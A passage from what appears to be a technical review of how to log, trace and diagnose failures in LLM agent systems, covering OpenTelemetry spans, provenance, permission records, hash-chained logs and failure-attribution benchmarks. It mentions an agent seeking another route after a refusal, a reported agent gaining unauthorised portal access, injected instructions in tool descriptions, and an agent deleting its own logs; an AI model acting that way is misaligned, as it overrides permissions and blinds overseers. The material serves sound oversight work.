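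The second bracket is the amount i adds when it joins the group S. The first bracket weights the groups so that φ_i is the average of this amount over all the orders in which the contributors could join. An exact calculation needs a value of v for each of the 2^n possible groups.

Zhu and colleagues object that most groups of an agent's components either can't run on their own or fail trivially. If planning and tool use both need the perception module's output, measuring their performance without that module is meaningless. They add that components multiply each other's effects instead of making separate contributions, and conclude that SHAP cannot meaningfully divide credit among them.

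Shapley values don't require contributors to act independently, so the point about multiplication is weaker than it looks. Suppose an agent needs its model, its harness and its database, succeeds in 90% of tasks with all three, and never succeeds with fewer. Then v is 0.9 for the full set and 0 for every other group, and the formula gives each component 0.3. These shares are well defined but don't help with diagnosis, because components that are all indispensable always get equal shares. For a single failed run, v is 0 for the full set as well, so every share is 0.

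The objection about removing components is better. But SHAP normally deals with a missing input by filling in values from other examples, and a developer can do something similar by replacing a component with an older or simpler version. Suppose the shop tests a new model and a new search tool against the old ones and finds these success rates:

| | Old search tool | New search tool |
|---|---|---|
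| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 60% | 90% |

The shares of the improvement are

model: ½ [(0.60 − 0.40) + (0.90 − 0.50)] = 0.30

search tool: ½ [(0.50 − 0.40) + (0.90 − 0.60)] = 0.20

The SHAP values of the two upgrades add up to the whole gain of 0.50, even though the upgrades help each other. SHAP across components therefore works only when something can stand in for a missing component. Even then, it wouldn't explain why one customer got the wrong refund, because it measures each upgrade's contribution across many tasks. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, and each needs many runs because an agent's results vary.

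These objections don't apply to circuit analysis. Activation patching replaces a part's value with one from another run, so no part is missing and the network can finish its computation. It also doesn't require results for every subset of parts. Researchers can still use SHAP on the text in the context, because a model can reply even when the harness leaves out one of five retrieved passages.

### The trace as a tree of timed operations

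If component explanations lack the inputs and the connections, the harness has to record them. The usual structure is a trace made up of spans. A span describes one operation and has a name, a start time, an end time, an identifier and the identifier of the operation that started it. These parent identifiers turn the spans into a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how this works for agents. (OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data.) The order lookup might produce this tree:

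```
invoke_agent shop-support      0.0 – 3.9 s
├─ chat                        0.1 – 1.4 s
├─ execute_tool get_order      1.5 – 2.0 s
└─ chat                        2.1 – 3.8 s
```

Each chat span is one call to the model. OpenTelemetry gives the example of an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. A tree like this would show whether the delay came from the model, a slow tool or repeated attempts.

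The tree does not show where information went. The final chat span and the get_order span are siblings, although the reply depends on the order data. To connect them, an investigator has to look at their content and match the call identifier in the tool's result to the same identifier in the messages the model received next. Without the content, only the sequence of events suggests a connection.

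By default, the record of an agent's run leaves out the text of its messages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in a version from April 2026, requires an agent span to include the names of the operation and the model's provider, plus an error type if the operation failed. It recommends token counts and makes the messages that the model received opt-in. A harness can therefore follow the conventions and keep none of the text that the model read. This default is meant to protect privacy, since prompts often contain personal data. VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, captures prompts and tool arguments only if the user changes a setting.

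The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry gives them the status "Development" and has moved them to a separate repository. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports no official release as of 21 August. The project's older list of attributes, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, covers model inputs, tool arguments and results, retrieval queries, and the identifiers and relevance scores of retrieved documents. It has no attributes for document versions, memory, permission decisions or human approval, though Wang reports that the new repository covers memory operations.

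A builder also has to decide where to record. Many companies send their model calls through a gateway, a service between their software and the model providers. Wang notes that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses planning, retrieval and tool calls that stay inside the harness. A trace from the gateway alone could contain both model calls in the order lookup but no span for get_order.

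### The text that the model received

Ezell and colleagues recommend complete records of inputs and outputs for both the model and the software around it (the harness), including filters and parsing code. Separate records matter because the harness can change text on its way to the model. They mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't observe all the error messages in the terminal. An investigator can establish that the harness dropped an error by comparing the terminal's output with the model's context. From the output alone, the model would seem to have ignored the error, and from the context alone, there would seem to have been no error.

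The record of the context should include the tool definitions. OpenTelemetry advises against storing their optional parts by default, because they can be large. But a tool's description can affect how the model uses the tool, and Ezell and colleagues warn that an attacker can hide instructions there.

Complete contexts take up a lot of space because each one repeats most of the one before. Suppose a run has 50 model calls and the context grows by 2,000 tokens before each. The 50 contexts add up to

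2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens

but contain only 100,000 tokens of distinct text. A harness can store each message once and keep an ordered list of message identifiers for every model call. If it shortens the conversation along the way, it has to store the shortened version as a new message, or the list will no longer reproduce what the model received.

Anyone who wants to repeat a model call also needs the settings. OpenTelemetry has attributes for the sampling temperature, which controls how much the choice of tokens varies, and for the random seed. It has separate attributes for the model the harness requested and the model that responded, because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". If an agent's behaviour changes overnight though the shop changed nothing, an investigator could start by comparing the two names.

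### One tool call

Here is an invented record of a refund, with the fields that an investigator is most likely to need:

```
time            2026-10-05 09:14:07.312 UTC
run and span    run 7f3a, span 05, requested in span 04
agent           support-agent 3.2, owner: customer service
acting for      customer 8812
call            issue_refund {"order_id": "4471", "amount_eur": 40}
scope           up to 100 EUR, this customer's orders only
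decision        allowed by refund policy v17, rule 3
approval        required above 25 EUR; employee 207, 09:13:52
raw result      {"status": "ok", "refund_id": "R-2093"}
sent to model   "Refund R-2093 issued."
order before    paid 40 EUR, refunded 0 EUR
order after     paid 40 EUR, refunded 40 EUR
```

The recorded arguments should be those the harness passed to the function, because the harness may have corrected or completed the model's text. The raw result and the text sent to the model are on separate lines for the same reason as the terminal output above.

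Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The status "ok" is only what the payment service returned. If the order still had a refund of 0 EUR afterwards, the agent would have relied on a result that looked successful and told the customer something false.

### Where remembered and retrieved text came from

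A note in an agent's memory may be weeks older than the run that uses it. Suppose the context contains the note "Customer 8812 now lives in Leeds", and the customer's parcel goes to a stranger. An investigator needs to know when the harness stored the note, which run and step produced it, and whether it came from the customer, a database, a web page or another agent. If the note replaced an older one, the record should include the old text. The record should also have an entry for each time the agent reads its memory, with the query, the notes that matched and the notes that reached the context.

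The provenance of a piece of information is the record of where it came from and when it entered the run. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, a trade publication, recommends recording which agent read each important input, because one agent's output can become another's input. When that happens, the two agents' traces need a link, such as a message identifier that appears in both. Without one, investigators can't trace the information back beyond the first message that arrived from outside the run.

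A retrieved document's identifier and relevance score are not enough to explain some errors. Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 and edits the policy document without changing its identifier. The agent then tells a customer "30 days". A trace that records only "doc_123, score 0.95" can't show whether the harness fetched an old copy or the model misstated the new one. A version number or a copy of the passage would show which happened.

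Ranks help diagnose a different failure, in which the right passage never reaches the context. If the harness retrieves ten passages and puts the top three into the context, the right passage may have ranked fourth or been missing from the index. The builder would fix the first problem by improving the ranking or letting in more passages, and the second by repairing the index. The builder can tell the two apart only if the harness records the candidates it left out.

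Even a perfect record of this kind shows only what the model was exposed to. In the Infosecurity Magazine piece, provenance records are meant to show whether an input influenced a decision, but a logger cannot observe that. Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent that had the same value in two places in its context, and they had to intervene to find out which copy the agent used. A complete record is better at ruling out influences. If the 14-day policy never entered the context, it can't have influenced the reply through the context, although the model could have learned a similar rule in training.

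The builder can test whether a passage influenced the agent by running the same step many times with and without it. If the agent answers "14 days" in 18 of 20 runs with the passage and in 3 of 20 without it, the passage clearly affects the answer. A single run with the passage and one without would be weak evidence, because the reply can vary even when the context stays the same.

### Who allowed the action

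The agent in the refund record has its own name, version and owner. The Infosecurity Magazine piece recommends a unique identity and a named owner for every agent, because shared service accounts and borrowed user access tokens make it hard to tell which agent acted. If three agents and a nightly script all use the account "shop-service", the payment log will contain the same name for every refund.

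The "acting for" line records delegated authority, authority that a person or another agent has passed on for a particular task. Customer 8812 is allowed to view only their own orders, but the shop's support agent may have a database account that can read everyone's. When the agent opens order 4471, the database can confirm that the account had access, but not that the customer did. If the support agent hands the task to a refund agent, the record should name both agents and the customer, so an investigator can check whether anyone passed on more authority than they had.

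The record has to give the scope and policy version that applied when the agent acted. If the shop lowers its refund limit to 30 EUR the next day, in version 18 of the policy, an auditor who checks the 40 EUR refund against the current rules would wrongly call it a violation. The reference to version 17 prevents that mistake. The Infosecurity Magazine piece also calls for recording the facts that the decision relied on, and recommends that a separate policy layer, rather than the model, make and record the decision. If the model's own explanation were the only evidence for why a refund was allowed, the investigator would be relying on the component under suspicion.

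The record should include refusals too. After a refusal, an agent may look for another way to reach the same result, and an investigator can recognise the second attempt only if the log contains the first. Since Claude Code removes a tool from the context when an operator denies it by name, the record should also list the tools the model was offered at each step. Otherwise the investigator can't tell whether the model chose not to call get_order or never had the option.

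A log without permission decisions shows only that an action happened. A successful refund shows that the payment service accepted the agent's credential, which could have been left over from another task. The entry "allowed by rule 3" shows that the refund was within the rules, but the customer may have asked only where the parcel was, or the employee who wrote rule 3 may have had no authority to set refund limits. The approval by employee 207 is better evidence, provided the record also includes what the employee saw on the screen, because a person who approved "refund order 4471" without seeing the amount did not approve 40 EUR.

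### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

All of this evidence depends on the log being complete and unaltered. A coding agent with command-line access to a computer can often edit files there, including its own log if the harness stores it on the same machine. An attacker who has taken control of the agent through text in a web page could make it delete the relevant entries. The agent could also delete them by accident while clearing out old files.

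The simplest protection is to have the harness send each entry to a separate service as soon as the event occurs, and to give the agent no credentials for that service. The service should accept new entries but refuse changes to old ones.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same fingerprint. For each new entry e_k, the service computes

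h_k = H(h_{k−1}, e_k)

so that every fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. If somebody alters entry 5 of 100, h_5 changes, and so do all the fingerprints up to h_100. An investigator who kept a copy of the original h_100 elsewhere can recompute the chain and discover the change. Without such a copy, an intruder who controls the service could alter the entry and recalculate every later fingerprint.

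A chain doesn't reveal an entry that was false or missing from the start. If the harness crashes before it records a tool call, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The best check is a record that somebody else controls. The payment provider keeps its own list of refunds, so a refund that appears there but not in the trace shows that the trace is missing an entry.

### What to keep and for how long

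Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from accident investigation in fields such as aviation to look for three kinds of cause. System factors are the developer's choices, including training, the standing instructions and the harness. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. They use "cognitive" only to classify observable behaviour and don't assume that agents think like people.

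To find these causes, they recommend that developers keep:

- complete inputs and outputs of the model and the harness's components, including written reasoning, with times and with identifiers for the session, the user (anonymised) and the component
- documentation of the system and a log of changes to the model's training and the harness
- details of how the agent used each tool, including its instructions, its means of access, its errors and the tool's state

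They want less in the incident report itself. It should give the exact model and system version, basic information about the tools, settings such as the temperature and seed where these aren't sensitive, and an activity log, which can be redacted. Investigators could then ask for the rest.

These are proposals, and Ezell and colleagues don't measure how often such records would lead an investigator to the right cause. Their list supports starting with records, but they don't think logs are always sufficient. In severe cases, they would give investigators access to the model itself, partly to find out which internal concepts or features explain its behaviour. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the reasoning behind its actions.

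Storage costs and privacy limit how long developers can keep all this. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar arrangement, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions. Some approved customers have agreements that the provider will keep nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that this may make a full investigation impossible.

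A default log retention period of 30 days may be too short. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and Services Australia received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. A log of the access kept for only 30 days would have expired nearly eight weeks before the notice.

The EU AI Act sets a longer minimum retention period for some systems' logs. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but an agent that only tracks parcels probably does not.

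These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 12 lists purposes for logging, such as detecting risks, but specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. A company could therefore keep a hiring agent's logs for six months and still find that they don't include the version of the job description that the agent read.

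## Can the record show which step went wrong?

The trace of a failed run can contain a hundred steps, most of them harmless. Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step responsible for the failure. Developers usually do this by reading the log, which is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs, about 27 minutes on each. Researchers have therefore tried using language models instead. To measure how well the models do this, the researchers first had to decide what makes a step responsible.

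### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have changed the outcome. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(t) be the run that results from replacing a mistaken action at step t with a correct one. The responsible step is

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0 }

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If C(τ, t) is the set of ways in which the run could feasibly continue after step t, their responsible step is

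t* = min { t : every continuation in C(τ, t) fails }

The two definitions can select different steps. Suppose a shop handles refunds with a team of agents, and one run goes like this:

1. A planning agent passes on a customer's request for a refund on order 4471.
2. A lookup agent misreads the number in the customer's photo and reports order 4417.
3. A refund agent drafts a refund of 40 EUR for order 4417.
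4. A checking agent, whose job is to compare the order with the customer's account, approves the draft.
5. A payment agent, which pays every approved refund, sends 40 EUR to a stranger.

Correcting the misread number at step 2 would have saved the run, and so would rejecting the draft at step 4. Step 2 came earlier, so the lookup agent is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' definition. But the checking agent could still have caught the mistake after step 2. Failure became inevitable only when it approved the draft at step 4, so the checking agent is at fault under Chen and colleagues' definition.

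A developer could reasonably want either answer. If the lookup agent will misread one photo in fifty no matter what anyone does, fixing the check will prevent more wrong refunds than trying again to improve the reading. If the team had no checking agent, the answer would be step 2 under both definitions.

Zhang and colleagues' definition can also count a harmless mistake as the responsible step, because it assumes that every action after a corrected step is made correct too. Suppose the planning agent had also misspelled the customer's name at step 1. If someone corrects the spelling and every later step, the refund reaches the right person, and the misspelling counts as the responsible step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the system itself continue from the corrected step. The lookup agent would then probably misread the photo again, and the run would still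 fail. But an agent's output varies, so the same correction may lead to success in one rerun and failure in another.

It is hard to say when a failure became inevitable, because a language model can produce almost any text. The payment agent might flag the order number once in ten thousand runs, so strictly speaking the refund was not certain to go wrong until the money had left. Chen and colleagues deal with this by considering each component's role. If a component is explicitly responsible for catching a mistake and doesn't, they count that as the point where the run became unrecoverable. The label then depends on how the builder divided up the work as well as on what happened.

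In both benchmarks, the labels come from people who read the logs and judged what a correction would have done. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Before Chen and colleagues' annotators discussed the runs, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then talked until they agreed, but some of the "errors" automatic methods make are probably cases where careful people would disagree.

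### What a model finds when it reads the log

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. The systems tried to answer questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of realistic tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and taking several steps. A program called CaptainAgent built 126 of the systems automatically, each for one question, and their runs last at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and last up to 130 steps.

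The researchers gave the logs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in three ways. With the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step that went wrong. With the step-by-step method, it reads the log one step at a time, decides whether each step contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds. With binary search, it picks which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. The table gives the average accuracy over short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

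| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' main results are 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in finding the step, but no single method achieved both. The all-at-once method was best at naming the agent but found the step less often than a random guess would. The researchers suggest that naming the agent requires a view of the whole conversation, while models have trouble finding one detail in a long text. The step-by-step method is worse at naming the agent because it has to judge each step without knowing what it led to.

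They also combined the two by having the model first name an agent from the whole log and then go through only that agent's steps. On the long runs this raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens per run, compared with 17,000 for the all-at-once method. On the longest runs, with 93 steps or more, all three original methods scored close to 0%.

A rough location is easier to find than the exact step. On the long runs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, which might save a developer some reading. Totals over many runs were also more reliable than single diagnoses. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. A shop might therefore learn which agent to improve by adding up a thousand diagnoses, even though any one of them could be wrong about what happened to a particular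 customer.

Having the correct answer to the task also helps. On short runs, the step-by-step method found the faulty step 25.5% of the time with that answer and 15.3% without it. Developers have the correct answers to their test questions, but a shop investigating a real complaint may not know at first what the agent should have done.

Newer models are much better at this. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several recent commercial models in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of short runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of long ones. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of long runs. The paper describes the commercial models as only modestly better than small open models on the long runs, but its own figures are 25% to 39% for the commercial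 models and 0% to 11% for the open ones. (Who&When has been public since 2025, so the newer models may have met some of it in training.)

### What fuller traces add

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. In the refund example, such a log would show the checking agent's approval but not whether the harness had given that agent the customer's account details. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the runs in Who&When are impossible to attribute reliably from outputs alone.

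The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, so its failures are attributed to functions such as planning and tool use, because naming the only agent would not help locate the failure. The benchmark provides the full input, output and any tool logs for each step, along with metadata for each run, including the agents' configuration and the system's code.

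The best method that worked from the stored trace was itself an agent. It could list the outputs of all steps, open one step to read its input and output, and submit an answer. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the trace:

| Trace available to the method | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
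| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

They report that full traces raise step accuracy from 17% to 30%, a relative gain of 76%, but the method still got the step wrong in about seven runs in ten. Accuracy in finding the component rose by 22%, also in relative terms. Inputs matter more for finding the step than the component because whether a decision was sensible depends on the information the component had. When the researchers also let the method rerun parts of the failed run, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

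Another team's results give some support to the importance of inputs. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Do, Fang and colleagues (2026) used TraceElephant but discarded the inputs. With GPT-4o and the all-at-once method, they found the right step in 5.8% of the Magentic-One runs they tested. Chen and colleagues, who kept the inputs, found it in 23.1%. Neither team gave the model the correct answer to the task, but their prompts and sets of runs differed, so the inputs may explain only part of the gap.

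Early mistakes are hard to find even with full traces. In Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues' method found the responsible step 52% of the time when it fell in the last third of the failing steps, but only 8% when it fell in the first third. A badly divided task may look fine until a search based on it comes back empty. Most of Magentic-One's responsible steps come early.

### Why naming the agent is easier

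Naming the faulty agent is easier than naming the faulty step partly because each agent can take many steps. If the web-browsing agent takes 20 of a run's 50 steps, a method that correctly names it still has 20 steps to choose from. Zheng and colleagues infer the agent from the predicted step, so a method gets the agent right whenever it picks the faulty step or any other step by the same agent. A method can also score well on naming the agent by learning which one usually fails, without analyzing the run.

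An agent's role is also a clue to whether it caused the failure. If an answer is wrong because the system never found a web page, the browsing agent is an obvious suspect. Chen and colleagues point out that identifying the faulty component depends on understanding roles and coordination, and a complete trace contains most of that information. Finding the faulty step requires comparing many similar actions by the same agent and knowing what the agent had learned by the time it took each one.

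Do and colleagues add a reason why methods tend to pick steps that are too late. After a mistake, the following steps start from a corrupted context and can look worse than the mistake itself, an effect they call downstream contamination. In one run from Who&When, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents' later attempts to recover also failed. A failed retry with a visible error message looks much more like the source of the problem than a plausible click does. If the same agent made the click and the retries, a method that blames a retry identifies the right agent but the wrong step.

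### Which kinds of mistake go with failure

A developer with hundreds of failed runs may want to know what kind of mistake keeps occurring. To study this, Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-5 read traces of agent runs from two benchmarks and check each run against six requirements, such as following a coherent plan and choosing suitable tools. They did not tell GPT-5 whether the run had succeeded. On TAU-bench Airline, a set of 50 simulated customer-service tasks, an agent using OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded 56% of the time. On AssistantBench, an agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded in two of 33 tasks.

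On the airline tasks, inconsistent state tracking stood out. For example, an agent might keep using a booking detail that no longer matches the booking system. GPT-5 found this problem in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with the problem and 73.5% of runs without it.

These percentages come from a small number of runs. They are consistent with 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the study elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. If state tracking were unrelated to failure, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The study tested six requirements, so if they are independent and none is related to failure, the chance of at least one such difference is nearer 15%.

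The finding also did not hold on AssistantBench, where GPT-5 flagged state tracking in 45.2% of failures and in one of the two successes. For this benchmark, the study highlights poor tool choice, which occurred in 48.4% of failures and neither success. But if nearly half of all runs contain a poor tool choice, two random runs would both lack one about 27% of the time, so two successes are too few to show what successful agents avoid.

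Even a firm association wouldn't show that inconsistent state tracking caused the failures, because a long, complicated request could make an agent lose track of a booking and also make it fail for other reasons. On the airline tasks in the same study, incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%), but this doesn't show that incorrect calls help an agent succeed. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were minor errors from which the agents recovered, and they acknowledge that their method mainly supports conclusions about correlation. To test for a cause, someone would have to correct the tracked state in a failed run and see whether the agent then succeeded.

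The study also compares traces with feature attribution, a family of methods that includes SHAP. On the simple task of sorting job adverts into IT and other work, feature attribution gave stable rankings of the important words. To apply it to agents, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no labels, one per requirement. They trained a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) to predict success from the labels, then used SHAP to explain the regression. SHAP ranked intent alignment, meaning whether the agent's actions served the user's goal, slightly above state tracking. The researchers conclude that feature attribution can summarise many runs but can't show where a single run failed.

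That conclusion follows largely from the setup. The six labels describe a whole run, so no method could have found the faulty step from them. SHAP also explained only the regression, not the language model inside the agent. GPT-5's reading of the trace names the requirement that a run violated, which is more useful to a developer, but the study doesn't check those readings against steps labelled by people.

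This comparison isn't evidence against mechanistic interpretability, which Chaduvula and colleagues explicitly leave out of their scope. They didn't train a probe on the agent's activations, patch those activations or trace a circuit, so their results can't show whether such methods would have located the failures.

### Attribution from a reader model's hidden states

Three papers from October 2026 use a model's hidden states, the activation vectors that pass from layer to layer, to find the responsible step. In all three, the hidden states belong to a model that reads the transcript after the run is over. The automatically built teams in Who&When ran on GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, while the models that read the transcripts are open ones such as Qwen3.5-9B. When one of these models processes the text of step 12, its activations represent that text and are not the activations of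 the agent that took the step.

Do and colleagues note that the reader could be the agent's own model if the developer has access to its internals. Even then, their method would not recover the agent's original activations, because the agent worked from its own instructions and tool definitions. The method instead gives the reader one message with the task and the steps so far, leaves out any system prompt, and drops the oldest steps when the text exceeds 8,192 tokens.

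Zheng and colleagues use linear probes. They run a small open model over each transcript, save the hidden state at the last token of every step, and train a probe to separate the responsible steps from the others. The probe then scores each step of a new transcript, and the highest-scoring step is the prediction. Using Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short runs and 28.6% of long ones. When the same model was prompted to identify the step, it was right in at most 14.3% of short runs and 7.1% of long ones.

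They conclude that the reader often "knows" the responsible step but doesn't name it in its answer. The probe's training could also explain at least some of the gap. Unlike the prompted reader, the probe learned from labelled examples in Who&When. It may have picked up patterns in the benchmark, such as where responsible steps usually fall, that the reader would never have used to answer the question.

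Zheng and colleagues also tried to use the hidden information to improve the reader's answers, with a method they call grafting. They find the attention heads in the reader that attend most to the responsible step in labelled runs, and let those heads vote on a step in a new run. They then strengthen that step's number in other heads that strongly influence the written answer. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, this raised step accuracy on short runs from 23.8% to 38.1%. The improvement confirms that the reader's attention contains useful clues about the transcript, but it doesn't show what the original agent attended to.

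Do and colleagues designed SOAP to deal with downstream contamination. It starts with failed runs in which nobody has marked the responsible step. The reader turns each step into a vector, and a standard decomposition finds the main directions of these vectors. Most steps are ordinary, so the directions mostly describe them. The method selects a band of these directions and gives a step a high score S if its vector has little component along that band.

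It then passes suspicion back from later steps to earlier ones. Let w_{i,t} be the share of the reader's attention that goes from step t to the earlier step i. The adjusted score of step i is

S̃_i = S_i + γ · [ Σ_{t>i} w_{i,t} S_t / Σ_{t>i} w_{i,t} ]

where γ sets how much the later steps count. For the last step, the added term is zero. Take a run with three steps, a misread order number, an approval and a payment, with scores of 3, 2 and 4. On these scores alone, the payment looks responsible. Suppose the reader's attention from the approval goes entirely to the misreading, and its attention from the payment is split equally between the two earlier steps. With γ = 0.6, the misreading gets

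3 + 0.6 × (1 × 2 + 0.5 × 4) / (1 + 0.5) = 4.6

The approval gets 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4 and the payment stays at 4, so the method now selects the misreading.

With Qwen3.5-9B as the reader, this adjustment raised accuracy on Who&When's short runs from 39.2% to 47.6%. On the long runs, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 34.5%, a gain of less than one run in a test set of 29. The method needs no step labels for training, as Do and colleagues say, but they used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as γ and the band of directions.

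Jin and colleagues found that raw hidden states do a poor job of separating the steps responsible for a failure from the rest. So they trained another network, ReCast, on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs to turn the hidden states of Qwen3.5-27B into more useful representations. It found the right step in 45.4% of Who&When's short runs and 33.3% of its long ones. The table compares these results with those from ordinary prompting.

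| Study | Method | Reader | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Step-by-step prompting | GPT-4o | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Prompting | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Prompting | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Linear probe | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Do and colleagues | SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
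| Jin and colleagues | ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The studies used different test runs, so small differences mean little. On the long runs, 39.3% is 11 of 28 runs and 34.5% is 10 of 29. Hidden states appear to let a small open model do about as well as a strong commercial model that reads the record and answers. Jin and colleagues report beating every method they compared, but the best step-by-step prompting scores in that comparison were 32.3% on short runs (Qwen3.5-27B) and 21.3% on long runs (DeepSeek V4 Flash). Every commercial model in Zheng and colleagues' tests scored higher.

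Jin and colleagues also report 91.4% for ReCast on Who&When Pro, a newer and much larger benchmark, after training it on four fifths of that benchmark. A random guess there is right 25.7% of the time, compared with 5.8% on the long runs of Who&When. ReCast reached 84.1% on AFTraj-2K, another benchmark with its own training runs. ASCon, which Jin and colleagues class as a method that doesn't use a model's internals, reached 83.0% after training on the same failed runs. Labelled examples from the same kind of system may matter more than access to hidden states. A team that has already diagnosed a thousand of its own system's failures could probably build a more accurate tool than these Who&When scores suggest.

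All of these methods need only the transcript, so they can be used on agents whose weights nobody outside the provider can examine. Relying on the transcript also limits what they can find. Suppose the checking agent compares the two order numbers incorrectly in one run and never compares them in another. If it writes "Approved" both times and the rest of the transcript is the same, the reader receives identical text and has identical hidden states, even though different computations led to the two approvals.

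## Do the model's internals reveal failures that the record misses?

The checking agent's activations might show whether it compared the two order numbers before it wrote "Approved". In 2026 several research groups used linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching to study the internals of models that call tools, and they found signs of upcoming mistakes in the activations. Few of the groups tried to get the same information from the text, so it is less clear whether a developer needs the activations to find those mistakes.

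### Reading the need for a tool

In May 2026 Tatsat and Shater published a monitor that reads a model's activations before each step of an agent's run. They tested it on two models with public weights, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. At each step the monitor averages the activations over the last 32 tokens of the context, converts the averages into features with existing sparse autoencoders, and applies two linear probes. One probe estimates whether the step needs a tool, and the other rates the coming tool call as low, medium or high risk.

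The training data come from Nemotron, an Nvidia function-calling dataset that gives a correct next action for each step. The first probe therefore learns whether the task requires a tool, not whether the model will call one. On held-out steps, it was right 75.3% of the time with GPT-OSS and 71.4% with Gemma. About half of those steps needed a tool, so always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%.

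The risk probe was right for 90.3% of tool calls with GPT-OSS and 88.5% with Gemma, but most calls in the data are low-risk. A monitor that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%. The probe is more useful than that comparison suggests, because it recognised 49 of 69 high-risk calls with GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 with Gemma. (Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels from keywords in the tools' names, so sending an email always counts as high-risk.)

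They also replayed 760 held-out runs with GPT-OSS, which failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about 258 of these 343 missed calls, or 75%. In the online shop, a harness could use such a probe to stop a reply when the customer's question needs an order lookup but the model's output doesn't contain one.

However, the probe also recognised 74% of all held-out steps that needed a tool, so it seems to detect the need about equally well whether or not the model goes on to make the call. The need depends on the task, which is described in the context, so a separate model reading the same text might flag the same steps without access to the weights. Tatsat and Shater rate the predictive strength of output and log monitoring as "limited" in a qualitative comparison, but they did not measure it.

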